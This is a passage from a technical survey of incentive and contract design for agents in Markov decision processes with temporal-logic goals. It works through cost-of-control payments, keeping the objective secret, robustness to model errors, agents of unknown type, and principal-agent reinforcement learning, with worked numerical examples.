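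The second algorithm has a proof that it converges to an equilibrium, but this equilibrium may not be achievable with the defender's sensors. The algorithm optimises the action probabilities separately for each state of the combined chain, even when the defender can't tell two states apart. To recover a controller based on observations, the designer must solve a system of linear equations, which may have no solution. For a junction robot with a useless sensor and no adversary, the algorithm would go right when the spill is on the left and left when it is on the right. It would return a success probability of 1, although no real controller could exceed 0.5. Zhou and colleagues found essentially the same error in the method of Bouton and colleagues.

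The reported probabilities therefore call for some caution. In the main experiment, a robot on a 5 × 4 grid must keep visiting a target without ever hitting an obstacle. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8, or 0.6 under attack. The table shows the probability of satisfying this task for different amounts of memory.

| Defender's memory states | No adversary | Defender ignores the adversary | Defender plans for an adversary with 1 memory state | Defender plans for an adversary with 2 memory states |
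|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Planning for the adversary recovers about half of what the defender would otherwise lose to the attacks. If the adversary gets a second memory state, the defender loses more than it can regain with three extra memory states of its own. In these results, the defender knows about the adversary's extra memory and can prepare for it.

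An adversary with more memory than the defender expected could do much more damage. Suppose the robot at the two doors alternates between them. An adversary with one memory state and no sensors can't match this pattern, so the robot gets through with probability 1. With two memory states, the adversary can alternate too and block the robot every time, which reduces the satisfaction probability to 0.

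A designer can avoid guessing how much memory the adversary has by testing the finished controller against an adversary that sees the world state, the automaton state and the controller's memory. This adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so a model checker can calculate the lowest satisfaction probability the adversary can force. No adversary with weaker sensors can push the probability lower, however much memory it has. The result is 0 for the robot that alternates between doors and 1 for the robot that tosses a coin. The bound may be too pessimistic if the real adversary sees very little, but the designer only needs to know which actions the adversary can take, not its other abilities.

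## How can a principal pay an agent to satisfy a logical objective?

A principal who cannot program an agent can offer to pay it instead. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* finds the cheapest offers that lead a self-interested agent to satisfy a co-safe LTL formula. The agent observes the full state and cares only about its own reward function R(s, a).

The two sides interact in rounds of N stages, where N is the agent's planning horizon:

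1. The principal announces a payment γₙ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s, action a and stage n of the round.
2. The agent finds the plan with the highest expected total of rewards and payments over the N stages.
3. It carries out the whole plan and collects the payment for each action it takes.
4. The next round starts from the state the agent has reached.

A person who plans her schedule one week at a time fits this description. The principal knows R, N and the transition probabilities, and always pays what it promised. It wants the highest possible satisfaction probability and, among the offers that achieve this, the lowest expected total payment. It would therefore pay any sum to raise the probability from 0.990 to 0.991.

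### The cost of control

The calculation starts from what the agent could earn without payments. Let V̄ₙ(s) be the most it can expect from stage n to the end of the round, and Q̄ₙ(s, a) the most it can expect if it first takes action a:

Q̄ₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V̄ₙ₊₁(s′)

V̄ₙ(s) = maxₐ Q̄ₙ(s, a), with V̄ equal to 0 after stage N

The difference V̄ₙ(s) − Q̄ₙ(s, a) is what the agent loses by choosing a. The cost of control adds a small increment ε > 0, which makes a the agent's unique best action:

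φₙ(s, a) = V̄ₙ(s) − Q̄ₙ(s, a) + ε

Suppose an agent in state s₀ can stay for a reward of 5 or go to s₁ for a reward of 2. In s₁ it can stay for a reward of 1 or finish for a reward of 0, after which it earns nothing more. The principal wants it to finish. If the agent plans one stage at a time, the principal must pay 5 − 2 = 3 to get it to s₁ and 1 − 0 = 1 to get it to finish, for a total of 4 plus two increments.

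With N = 2, the price of an action depends on when the agent takes it. At stage 1, an agent in s₀ could stay twice and earn 10. If it goes instead, it earns 2 and then at most 1, so the principal must make up a difference of 7. At stage 2 the difference is only 3. Finishing costs 2 at stage 1 and 1 at stage 2. The principal can therefore choose between these plans (increments omitted):

| Plan | Payments | Steps |
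|---|---|---|
| Go at once, finish at stage 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 2 |
| Stay, go at stage 2, finish at stage 1 of the next round | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Stay, go at stage 2, stay, finish at stage 2 of the next round | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

Waiting for the last stage of the first round lowers the total from 8 to 5, and waiting for the last stage of the second round as well lowers it to 4.

Within each round, the payments add up to the reward the agent gives up compared with its best unpaid plan. An agent that goes at once and then finishes earns 2 instead of 10, so the principal pays it 8. The principal could not induce the same plan for less, because the agent can always ignore the offers and earn V̄₁.

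The principal compensates the agent only for losses the agent counts, and the agent doesn't look beyond the current round. Over 20 stages, an agent left alone in s₀ would earn 100, but under the cheapest plan for N = 2 it earns 8 in rewards and about 4 in payments. A longer horizon doesn't protect the agent, because for any N the principal can schedule each costly move for the last stage of a round and still pay only about 4.

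### Finding the cheapest behaviour

Because prices depend on the stage, the principal plans on an expanded MDP whose states are pairs (s, n) of a state and a stage, with n returning to 1 after stage N. For a general co-safe formula, the principal also adds the state q of the task automaton. Accepting states and states from which success is impossible become absorbing, because the principal has no reason to pay once either is reached.

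A standard linear program gives the highest achievable satisfaction probability, p\*. A second one then finds the cheapest way to achieve it. Write x for a state (s, n, q) that is not absorbing, and λ(x, a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in x. The program is to

minimise Σ λ(x, a) · φ(x, a)

subject to Σ λ(x, a) · r(x, a) = p\*

and, for every x, Σₐ λ(x, a) = α(x) + Σ P(x′, a, x) · λ(x′, a), with all λ(x, a) ≥ 0.

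Here r(x, a) is the probability that the action leads straight to an accepting state, and α(x) is 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. The last equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it.

The solution may mix several actions in one state. The principal can't use such a mixture, because its payments can only make one action the best or leave the agent indifferent, and an indifferent agent needn't mix in the right proportions. Choosing an arbitrary action with λ(x, a) > 0 instead can reduce the satisfaction probability. In an example from the paper, the agent moves from s₀ to s₁, where it can return to s₀ at no cost to the principal or continue to the target at a cost of 1. Looping once before continuing costs no more than continuing at once, so the program may return a solution that uses both actions in s₁. If the principal then picks "return", the agent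 loops forever and the satisfaction probability falls to 0.

A further linear program removes such loops by minimising the expected number of steps, Σ λ(x, a), while keeping the probability at p\* and the cost at its minimum. In the example, the expected number of steps falls from four to two, and "return" is no longer used. The appendix to *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* proves that any action still in use is then safe to choose every time.

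In the example, the loop costs the principal exactly zero. If every action carries an increment, each trip round the loop costs the principal something, so the cost-minimising program already rules the loop out. The further program matters when the principal calculates with ε = 0, or with an ε so small that it is lost in the solver's rounding.

All these programs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of expanded states, which is |S| · N · |Q| for an automaton with |Q| states, though the automaton can be very large. This efficiency depends on the principal having no fixed budget. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) cites a proof that a related problem with a budget is NP-hard even when the principal knows the agent's reward. It also shows that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the principal doesn't know which of several reward functions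 the agent has.

A principal who needed the objective satisfied with a probability of only 0.9 might pay less, but the cheapest behaviour could then have to be random. The principal could toss a coin before the run to choose between two payment schedules, much as Kalagarla and colleagues' agent draws one of several policies.

### Why there is no cheapest offer

If the principal pays exactly 3 for going from s₀ in the one-stage example, the agent is indifferent and may stay. Any payment above 3 is enough to make it go, but there is no smallest such payment. The principal can therefore bring the total arbitrarily close to 4 but never down to 4 itself.

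Savas and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does whatever is worst for the principal. Under this assumption, ties can also increase the expected total payment when every tied action leads to the target. In one of their examples, two actions each carry a payment of 2. The first reaches the target at once, while the second reaches it with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that keeps choosing the second action collects 4 on average instead of 2.

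The principal can keep the extra cost below any chosen κ by setting each increment to κ/T, where T is the average number of steps the cheapest plan takes. For κ = 0.01, the increment is 0.005 per step in the two-step plan and 0.0025 in the four-step plan.

The design in *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* attaches an increment to one action in every state at every stage, even if the agent would have taken that action anyway. This raises the value of all states at stage n by the same amount, (N + 1 − n)ε. Later increments therefore don't distort the agent's earlier choices by making one state more attractive than another.

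### Two grid experiments

The first experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards between 0 and 9 for each move, and an agent that plans one stage at a time. Without payments, the agent moves back and forth between two cells forever. The principal wants it to go from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one. The shortest path takes 8 steps and costs the principal 12 units, while the cheapest takes 10 steps and costs 9. A principal that wants the agent to arrive sooner could add a penalty for each step to φ. The shorter path becomes the better choice once this penalty exceeds 1.5 units per step.

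In the second experiment, the agent plans four stages at a time and must visit A, then B, then C. It earns 2 for moving into the top-left cell and 5 for moving into the top-right cell, which is C. Without payments, it goes to C along the top of the grid. The principal gets it to take a lower route by paying 2 + ε for the first move to the right and ε for each of the other twelve moves, a total of 2 + 13ε.

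At the third stage, the principal pays the agent to move "down" into the wall, which keeps it in place for one stage. The agent then starts its second round in the cell to the left of B. It cannot earn anything with any four-stage plan from there, or from the cells it passes through during that round. The agent gives up nothing by following the principal's route, so the increments alone are enough.

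### When can the principal keep its objective secret?

A payment schedule computed on the product can offer different payments in the same model state, depending on the automaton state. The agent can use such a schedule only if the principal shares the automaton, which amounts to revealing the formula. A principal who wants to keep the formula secret needs a schedule that depends only on the model state and the stage.

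Sometimes no such schedule achieves the highest probability. In Example 2 of the paper, the agent starts in s₀ and must visit B and then C. It has two actions there:

- a₁ leaves it in s₀ with probability 0.2, takes it to a dead end with probability 0.4, and takes it to B with probability 0.4, from where it returns to s₀;
- a₂ takes it to C, where it stays.

The best policy is to repeat a₁ until the agent has visited B, then take a₂. Since the agent is equally likely to reach the dead end or B first, this succeeds with probability 0.5.

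Suppose the agent plans three stages at a time. It can reach s₀ at stage 3 in two ways. With probability 0.4 it has been to B and come back, and should now take a₂. With probability 0.04 it has stayed in s₀ twice, and should take a₁ again. A secret schedule has only one entry for s₀ at stage 3. If the principal pays for a₂, an agent that hasn't visited B loses its remaining 0.5 chance of satisfying the objective, which lowers the overall probability by 0.02. If the principal pays for a₁, an agent that has visited B must risk the dead end again, and the overall probability falls to about 0.34.

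A secret schedule can therefore achieve at most 0.48. The paper prints 0.46, which seems to be a slip, but it correctly concludes that 0.5 is out of reach. Secrecy lowers the result only slightly here, though, and a principal satisfied with 0.48 wouldn't need to disclose anything.

The paper proves that secrecy costs nothing if, under the intended behaviour, each combination of state and stage can occur with only one automaton state. Two simpler conditions are also sufficient:

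- **Deterministic transitions.** The paid agent follows a single path, so the principal knows in advance what the agent will have done by each stage.
- **A horizon of one stage.** The principal sees where the agent has been before making each offer, so it always knows the automaton state.

None of these conditions is necessary. The cost of control doesn't depend on the automaton state, so a single entry also works when two automaton states require the same action.

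### What if the agent would object?

The paper considers secrecy because the principal may be an adversary. The agent would reject the offers if it knew its behaviour would help an enemy, but it may accept them if it doesn't know the goal.

An outsider can more easily pay an agent to do harm when the objective is a formula about the order of events, because each step can be harmless on its own. Suppose an outsider pays a warehouse robot to pick up a parcel, pass the loading door and put the parcel down in the car park. The robot does each of these things in its normal work, but in this order they amount to theft. Its reward R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so it can't penalise the sequence unless the state records what happened earlier. To protect itself, the robot would need an automaton that tracks forbidden sequences, with a penalty for completing one. The outsider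 would then have to compensate the robot for the penalty, which might make the theft too expensive.

The agent may also be able to work out the objective from the offers. The published design names one paid action for every state, so the agent could simulate its own behaviour and see where the payments lead. The payments also stop once the agent has satisfied the formula or can no longer do so, but that is too late to warn the agent. Economists study a related "informed principal" problem, in which an agent treats an offer as evidence about what the principal knows, and *Opaque Contracts* (2023) draws on this literature. The agent in the 2019 model makes no such inference. Guaranteeing that the principal needn't state its objective is therefore much weaker than guaranteeing that the agent can't discover it.

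Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study a similar problem from the agent's side in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker changes the agent's rewards as little as possible while making a target policy uniquely optimal. The agent sees only the altered rewards and looks for a policy with good worst-case performance under the true ones. The paper proves lower bounds on how well that policy performs. A paid agent is better placed because it knows which part of its income comes from the principal and can refuse any offer that would change its behaviour, though it would then also turn down honest work.

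Misleading an agent can be legitimate. The main application in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a network defender who plants fake hosts to lure an attacker away from real ones.

### Small errors in the principal's model

The cheapest offers are fragile because they leave the agent almost indifferent between accepting and refusing. If staying in s₀ is worth 5.1 instead of 5, an agent that plans one stage at a time refuses a payment of 3.005 and never moves. This 2 per cent error in one reward lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

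The principal can guard against errors in its reward estimates by choosing a larger ε. If each reward may be wrong by up to δ, the comparison between two N-stage plans may be wrong by up to 2Nδ, so any ε above 2Nδ is enough. For N = 1 and δ = 0.1, the total payment rises from 4 to a little over 4.4. The principal can't rely on asking the agent for its rewards, because the agent can get a higher offer by claiming to earn 6 in s₀. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) calls the resulting extra payment an unavoidable "information rent".

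Wu and colleagues look for payments with a safety margin. Their principal has a fixed budget and attaches payments to places instead of actions. In one example, an agent can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the principal has 1 unit to place on the way to the second. Spending all of it produces a tie and leaves nothing to break it. In another example, two routes pass through the same paid cell and end at the same goal, so no payment can make either one uniquely best. This tie is harmless because both routes give the principal what it wants. Wu and colleagues prove that payments with a margin exist if the principal could achieve its best result without spending the whole budget, assuming ties are broken in its favour. The principal then does equally well even if the agent slightly misperceives the payments.

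A margin also helps when agents make mistakes. In a common model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value divided by τ, where a larger τ means more mistakes. With τ = 0.1 and an increment of 0.005, the one-stage agent in s₀ accepts the offer to go only 51 per cent of the time. To raise this to 99 per cent, the principal needs an increment of about 0.46. Here a refusal only causes delay, because the agent gets the same offer again. If the alternative action led into a spill, almost half of all runs would fail with the 0.005 increment.

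The assumption that the agent carries out its whole plan matters even more. Suppose the agent with N = 2 replans after every stage, always looking two stages ahead, while the principal uses the four-step schedule. At stage 1, the agent plans to stay and then collect the payment for going. At stage 2, staying for two more stages is worth about 10 and going only about 6, so the agent stays again. It makes the same choice at every later stage and never leaves s₀.

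The agent may also be wrong about how the world works. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the true transition probabilities and an agent who plans with different ones. In random worlds with five states, three actions and three stages, the principal promised this agent more than it promised an agent with the correct model, but paid it less, because some of the promised payments depended on events that were rarer than the agent believed. The agent overestimated its earnings and the principal gained, so a selfish principal has a reason not to correct the agent's mistake. But the principal needs to know what the agent believes, and even small errors in its estimate could cause it significant losses.

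### Paying an agent with noisy sensors

None of these methods applies directly to an agent that can't see the full state. Its choices depend on its belief about the state, so the cost of control also depends on that belief. The principal can't calculate this cost without knowing what the agent has observed. Even a principal who sees every observation would have to plan for each possible history.

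The junction example shows how much this can change the right payment. As before, the left corridor saves the robot 3 units of effort and the robot is indifferent to the spill, so a payment just above 3 is enough if it sees everything. Now suppose a reading takes 1 unit of effort, and the principal finds out afterwards where the spill was and pays p if the robot went right when the spill was on the left.

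With the noisy sensor, the robot has three sensible options. Going left without a reading is worth 3, going right without one is worth 0.5p, and taking one reading and following it is worth 0.4p + 0.65. The robot therefore takes a reading only if p is between 5.875 and 6.5. It always goes left if the payment is lower and always goes right if it is higher, because the bonus is then large enough to justify the risk. In both cases it drives into the spill with probability 0.5, compared with 0.15 if it takes the reading.

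The principal could instead pay for avoiding the spill in either corridor. This removes the upper limit, but the payment must then exceed 6.71, and the principal must pay in 85 per cent of runs instead of 40 per cent.

### Why should the agent believe the offer?

The model assumes that the principal always pays. Without this assumption, the agent in the one-stage example never leaves s₀. Once the agent has finished, the principal has what it wanted and no reason to make the last payment, so an agent that foresees this stays in s₁. The principal then gains nothing from getting the agent to s₁, so it has no reason to pay for that move either. Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can take the money and stay where it is.

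The timing of payments affects how much the agent must trust the principal. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) shows that a principal who relies on an agent's reports can postpone every payment to the end without weakening the incentives. The same idea works here within a single round. An agent with N = 2 that goes at once and then finishes could receive the whole 8 for finishing, instead of 7 and then 1, but it would then do all the work before receiving anything. The principal can't postpone payments beyond the round, because the agent ignores anything that comes later.

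*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which software acts as a third party, holding the payment until the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that it has completed the task. This prevents the principal from withholding the money once the task is proved complete and the agent from collecting it early. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI agent receives 300 euros once it can prove that it has booked hotels for three nights and obtained a visa.

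Binding promises also help hostile principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it supports extortion as well as cooperation. If the escrow software releases the money only on proof that the agent has achieved the goal, the contract has to state the goal, and the agent can read it before accepting. But if the software releases a separate sum for each action, the principal can bind itself to pay while keeping its objective secret.

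## What if the principal does not know the agent's aims or cannot see what it does?

The principal needs the agent's reward function to calculate the cost of control, and it has to see that the agent took an action to pay for it. An online retailer sees every purchase but can only guess how big a discount each customer needs. An employer may know how much pay a worker would want for a given effort but see only the results.

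### Agents of unknown type

Savas and colleagues model the retailer's problem with a finite list of agent types, each with its own reward function. The principal knows the list but not the agent's type. It must lead the agent to a target with the highest possible probability, whatever the type, while keeping the expected payment to the most expensive type as low as possible. They call this the behaviour modification problem. The agent sees the full state and plans one stage at a time, and the principal can base each offer on the full history so far.

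The simplest solution is to offer the highest price that any type would demand, but this can be wasteful. Take the earlier agent that has to go from s₀ to s₁ and then finish, and suppose that it has one of two types (increments omitted):

| Type | Price of going | Price of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A principal that always offers the higher price pays 3 + 3 = 6 to either type. A more patient principal starts by offering slightly more than 1 for going. Type B accepts and type A stays, so the response reveals the type. If the agent is type A, the principal then raises its offer to 3. In s₁ it offers 1 to type A or 3 to type B, so it pays either type a total of 4.

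The principal can safely use this test only if a refusal does no harm beyond the delay. The test also depends on the agent being short-sighted, because a type B agent that looked ahead could refuse the first offer, be mistaken for type A and collect 3 in each state.

Savas and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard by adapting the hardness proof for POMDPs. The principal's position resembles a POMDP in which the agent's type is a hidden state that never changes and each response is an observation. If the offers can't depend on past responses, the problem is NP-complete, even when every action's outcome is certain. It remains NP-complete if the principal may also pay for only one action in each state. For both NP-complete versions, a mixed-integer program finds the best offers, and a faster local search finds reasonable ones.

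Some problems with hidden preferences are easier. In *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012), the principal minimises its expected cost instead of its worst-case cost, and the agent is again short-sighted. If the agent's preferences never change and it has only one alternative action, the principal's POMDP reduces exactly to an MDP of polynomial size. With several alternatives, the reduction is approximate.

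The behaviour modification problem also becomes easy if one type demands at least as much as every other type for every action in every state. Suppose type C, with prices 2 and 1, replaces type B. The principal can then treat every agent as type A and use the linear programs for a known agent, which can be solved in polynomial time. The principal pays 4, and no scheme has a lower worst-case cost, because the agent may be type A. This overpays type C by 1, but that doesn't affect the worst-case cost. A retailer with mostly type C customers would do better on average by offering 2 first.

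### Learning preferences while paying

The principal may not have a list of the agent's possible types. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) describes a planner that estimates the agents' preferences from their responses and adjusts its incentives as it learns. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound on how much the planner loses while learning.

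In their model, the planner and n agents interact over many rounds. In each round, agent i chooses a number xᵢ from an interval, such as how much electricity to use in the evening. Its private cost may depend on the other agents' choices too. The planner adds a charge of

pᵢxᵢ + (uᵢ* − pᵢxᵢ*)

where xᵢ* is the choice the planner wants and uᵢ* is the charge it wants to make at that choice. A negative charge is a payment. The price pᵢ steers the agent, and the bracket ensures that the charge at xᵢ* is always uᵢ*.

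Suppose a household's private cost is (x − 3)², so it uses 3 units if left alone, and the planner wants it to use 2. The right price is 2 per unit. The planner doesn't know this price, but it assumes the household's marginal cost has the form θ₀ + θ₁x. The household chooses x so that θ₀ + θ₁x + p = 0, unless it reaches an end of its interval. If it uses 3 units at a price of 0 and 1 unit at a price of 4, the two equations give θ₀ = −6 and θ₁ = 2, and the planner can work out the right price. The method discards responses at the ends of the interval, because the household might have chosen a value outside the interval if it could.

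With noisy data, the planner fits the parameters by least squares. If it has collected too little information, it tries random prices and updates its estimates. Otherwise it charges the prices that its current estimates imply. It has to keep experimenting because a constant price produces the same equation every time. The information it needs by round t grows roughly as √t log t, so experiments take up a shrinking share of the rounds. This share falls by a factor of about 6.7 between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000.

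Vasileiou and colleagues measure regret by squaring the gap between each round's social cost and the lowest possible social cost, then adding up the squares. With probability 1, this sum grows no faster than √t log t, so the average squared gap goes to zero. Squaring shrinks small gaps, so a gap of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. Society's actual loss is the plain sum of the gaps, for which the theorem implies only a bound of t^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

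The bound also doesn't specify how long the planner has to wait. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulated an earlier version for agents whose costs don't affect each other. The results matched the predicted rates, but when the random prices varied too little, the average regret hardly fell during the simulation.

The basic version of the newer method assumes, oddly, that the agents respond exactly and only the record of the prices is noisy. A planner that remembered its own prices could solve for the parameters exactly after a few informative rounds. The more realistic version lets the agents' costs fluctuate. Ordinary least squares is then biased, because the fluctuations change the responses that the regression uses as inputs. The planner therefore offers each experimental price three times. It uses two responses, whose fluctuations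 are independent, to remove the bias, and the third to check that the agents are far enough from the ends of their intervals. The rates stay the same, although the comparison is now with a planner that knows the agents' preferences but faces the same fluctuations.

The method also assumes that the marginal costs are polynomials of a known degree, and that a convexity condition ensures each set of prices has exactly one Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its choice alone. The agents must reach this equilibrium immediately in every round, keep the same preferences throughout, and not distort their choices to get better prices later. *When the Agent Learns Too* relaxes one of these assumptions by studying an agent that is still learning its own rewards.

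The method also doesn't apply directly to an MDP, because no state carries over between rounds. Each choice reveals less when the agent has only a few discrete actions, because accepting or refusing shows only whether the offer exceeded the agent's price. If the principal knows the price is between 0 and 8, three offers can narrow it to a range of width 1, but only if the agent keeps facing the same decision.

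### Payments with a safety margin

A principal that knows the agent's rewards approximately can leave a safety margin instead of learning more about them. The margin is the largest total change in payments that is certain to leave the agent's plan optimal. In their work on robust reward design, Wu and colleagues divide the possible payment schedules into regions according to which plan is optimal for the agent. The cheapest schedules lie on the borders, so they look for a schedule inside a region that is best for the principal. A mixed-integer linear program finds such a schedule if one exists.

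They also bound the loss when the agent makes mistakes. With the error parameter τ from the earlier example, the principal keeps at least this share of its best result:

1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and b is how much more the agent values its best plan than the best deterministic plan that isn't optimal. With five actions, b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee is 68 per cent for τ = 0.01, and there is no guarantee once τ exceeds about 0.03. An agent with τ = 0.05 may still behave well, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. A principal with money left over can increase b by making the alternatives relatively less attractive.

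### Paying for results instead of actions

When the principal can't see the agent's actions, it can only pay for their results. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example whose numbers could describe a courier. Making an effort costs the courier 0.8 and raises the probability that the parcel arrives on time from 0.1 to 0.9. An on-time parcel is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, and a late one is worth nothing. The principal can't fine the courier.

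If the principal could see the effort, it would pay just over 0.8 for it. Because it can't, it has to promise an amount b for success, and the courier makes the effort only if 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b. The smallest such b is 1, which leaves the courier indifferent, but contract models usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. The expected payment is then 0.9, so the courier gains 0.1 beyond its costs, and the principal earns 0.5. Without a contract, the principal would earn 0.16.

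Now suppose the courier works two shifts and always returns to the same depot in between. If payments depend only on the current state, the step and the result, the principal's best option is to offer the same contract twice, earning 1 in total. It does better by announcing that a courier who fails in the first shift will get no contract in the second. Failing in the first shift then loses the courier the 0.1 it expects to gain from the second, so a payment of 0.9 for the first success is enough. The principal loses some income after a failure, but its expected total rises to about 1.06.

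*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that payments based only on the current state and step can be worse than payments that use the history. Approximating the best payments that ignore the history is NP-hard beyond a certain accuracy. But the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best history-dependent payments, even though there are exponentially many histories.

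The algorithm is efficient because the principal needs to remember only one number, the total future gain it has promised the agent. After the courier's first shift, this promise is 0.1 if the courier succeeded and 0 if it failed. The contract depends on the current state and promise, and the result of each step determines the next promise. The algorithm rounds the promises to a grid and works backwards from the last step. Rounding might let the agent gain up to ε by deviating. The principal corrects this by multiplying its payments by 1 − √ε and giving the agent a share √ε of its own reward. Over H steps, the principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε from this correction if its reward per step is at most 1.

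The threat to the courier works only if the principal can commit to carrying it out. After a failed first shift, the principal would rather offer the usual contract and earn 0.5 than carry out the threat and earn 0.16. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal's contract is its best choice from every state onwards. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best plan for the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given the agent's responses. In a problem with T steps, it reaches an equilibrium after at most T + 1 rounds. For larger problems they use deep Q-learning, which came close to the equilibrium on randomly generated game trees.

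The polynomial-time algorithm in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from the last step. In each state, it finds the cheapest payments that would make each action the agent's best, then selects the action worth most to the principal. The paper defines the optimal contract as the best one the principal can commit to, but the algorithm doesn't always find it. If the courier starts its second shift from a different depot after a failure, payments based on the current state can carry out the threat, so a total of 1.06 is available. The algorithm still returns contracts worth 1, because it treats each second-shift state as a separate problem and never gives up income there to save on the first shift.

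### When the state is hidden as well

In the contract models above, both sides see the state. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, drop this assumption and let the two sides communicate. Before the run, the principal commits to a policy that may depend on the whole history. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The principal and the agent each receive a private observation.
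2. The agent reports its observation, truthfully or not.
3. The principal recommends an action, which the agent may ignore.
4. Both act, both receive rewards, and the world moves to a new state.

This model can treat payments as actions of the principal, provided that the principal chooses from a finite list of amounts. The principal and the agent both plan ahead to the end of the run.

The problem includes ordinary POMDPs as the special case where the principal and agent have identical rewards and nothing to tell each other, so finding the principal's best policy is PSPACE-hard even for a fixed number of steps. Wu, Chen and colleagues assume a visible state because planning becomes intractable if either side sees the state only partially. Gan and colleagues note that the problem is still hard if the principal sees everything but the agent doesn't.

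An efficient algorithm exists under hindsight observability, where the principal and the agent both learn the state, the observations and the actions at the end of each step. Both then know the past, so the latest state and actions determine what can happen next. The rest of the history matters only through the principal's promises.

For each combination of state and actions, the algorithm computes the pairs of future values, one for the principal and one for the agent, that the principal can bring about. It starts at the last step, where both values are zero, and works backwards. A pair is achievable if it equals the expected immediate rewards plus achievable future pairs, and if the agent can't gain by lying or disobeying. These conditions can be written as linear constraints. Since each set of pairs is two-dimensional, the algorithm can approximate it with a polygon. During the run, the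 principal starts from the pair with the highest value for itself and then keeps the promises that go with it. The resulting policy is within ε of the best one, and computing each decision takes time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of steps and 1/ε.

Gan and colleagues also cover the case where neither the principal nor the agent knows the transition probabilities. Over T runs, each side's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). But while both sides learn, the agent has to report truthfully and follow recommendations, even when it could gain a little by deviating.

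Hindsight observability excludes the uncertainty that makes many POMDPs difficult. If the robot at the junction learned the spill's location after its first reading, it would never need a second one. The condition fits a robot that faces a new spill every day, makes one decision, and learns in the evening where the spill was.

### From rewards back to formulas

Most of these methods use rewards, but some can handle co-safe formulas by taking the product of the model and a task automaton. As in the single-agent methods, a reward of 1 is given when the product first enters an accepting state, so the principal's expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability. The agent's own rewards don't change. In the behaviour modification problem, the accepting states become the target. If one type of agent demands the most in the original model, it also does in the product, because a short-sighted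 agent's prices don't depend on the automaton state.

The contract models maximise the principal's reward minus its payments, so the designer must also decide how much money a unit of satisfaction probability is worth. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* avoids this choice by having the principal put satisfaction probability ahead of payments.

The principal can make payments depend on the automaton state only if it knows the labels of the states the agent has visited. Hidden actions don't prevent this if the propositions describe states. But if the task is to scan each parcel before loading it, and the principal sees only loaded parcels, it can't tell whether the agent scanned them first. A scanner log that both can read would solve this.

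The agent also has to predict its reward. If the junction robot is 95 per cent sure that it avoided the spill, a bonus of 10 for arriving unharmed has an expected value of 9.5. If the principal never finds out whether the robot touched the spill, it can't award this bonus correctly. Inspecting the wheels at the end would be enough, provided that the robot plans that far ahead.

Searches of preprints found no work that combines temporal-logic objectives, incentives and an agent with partial observation, but the searches did not cover every neighbouring field. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) comes close in one respect, because its principal has a temporal-logic goal and a limited budget for influencing several agents.

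The combined problem is at least as hard as planning for a POMDP. An agent with no preferences of its own would follow any instructions for a tiny payment, so the principal's best satisfaction probability would be the same as if it controlled the agent directly. The result of Madani and colleagues therefore implies that, without a deadline, it is undecidable whether the principal can achieve a given probability. The problem is much easier with a fixed number of steps and hindsight observability. Both sides learn the labels after each step and can update the automaton, so the algorithm of Gan and colleagues can run on the product.

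## How can incentives steer several agents that have logical goals of their own?

A payment to one agent can change what the others do. If a principal pays one robot to keep out of an aisle, a second robot that used to avoid the aisle may start using it. The principal therefore has to predict how the agents will respond to each other as well as to its offers.

The usual model is a concurrent game. In each round, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and these actions and the current state determine the next state. The game never ends and involves no chance. Each agent's strategy is a finite-state controller that reads everyone's past actions, so the agents always know the state, unlike the robot at the junction. Together, the agents' strategies produce a single infinite run.

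The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own. As *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) notes, a concurrent game may have several equilibria in deterministic strategies, or none. A principal can therefore require its formula to hold in at least one equilibrium (the weak version), or require that an equilibrium exists and that the formula holds in all of them (the strong version).

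### Subsidies within a budget

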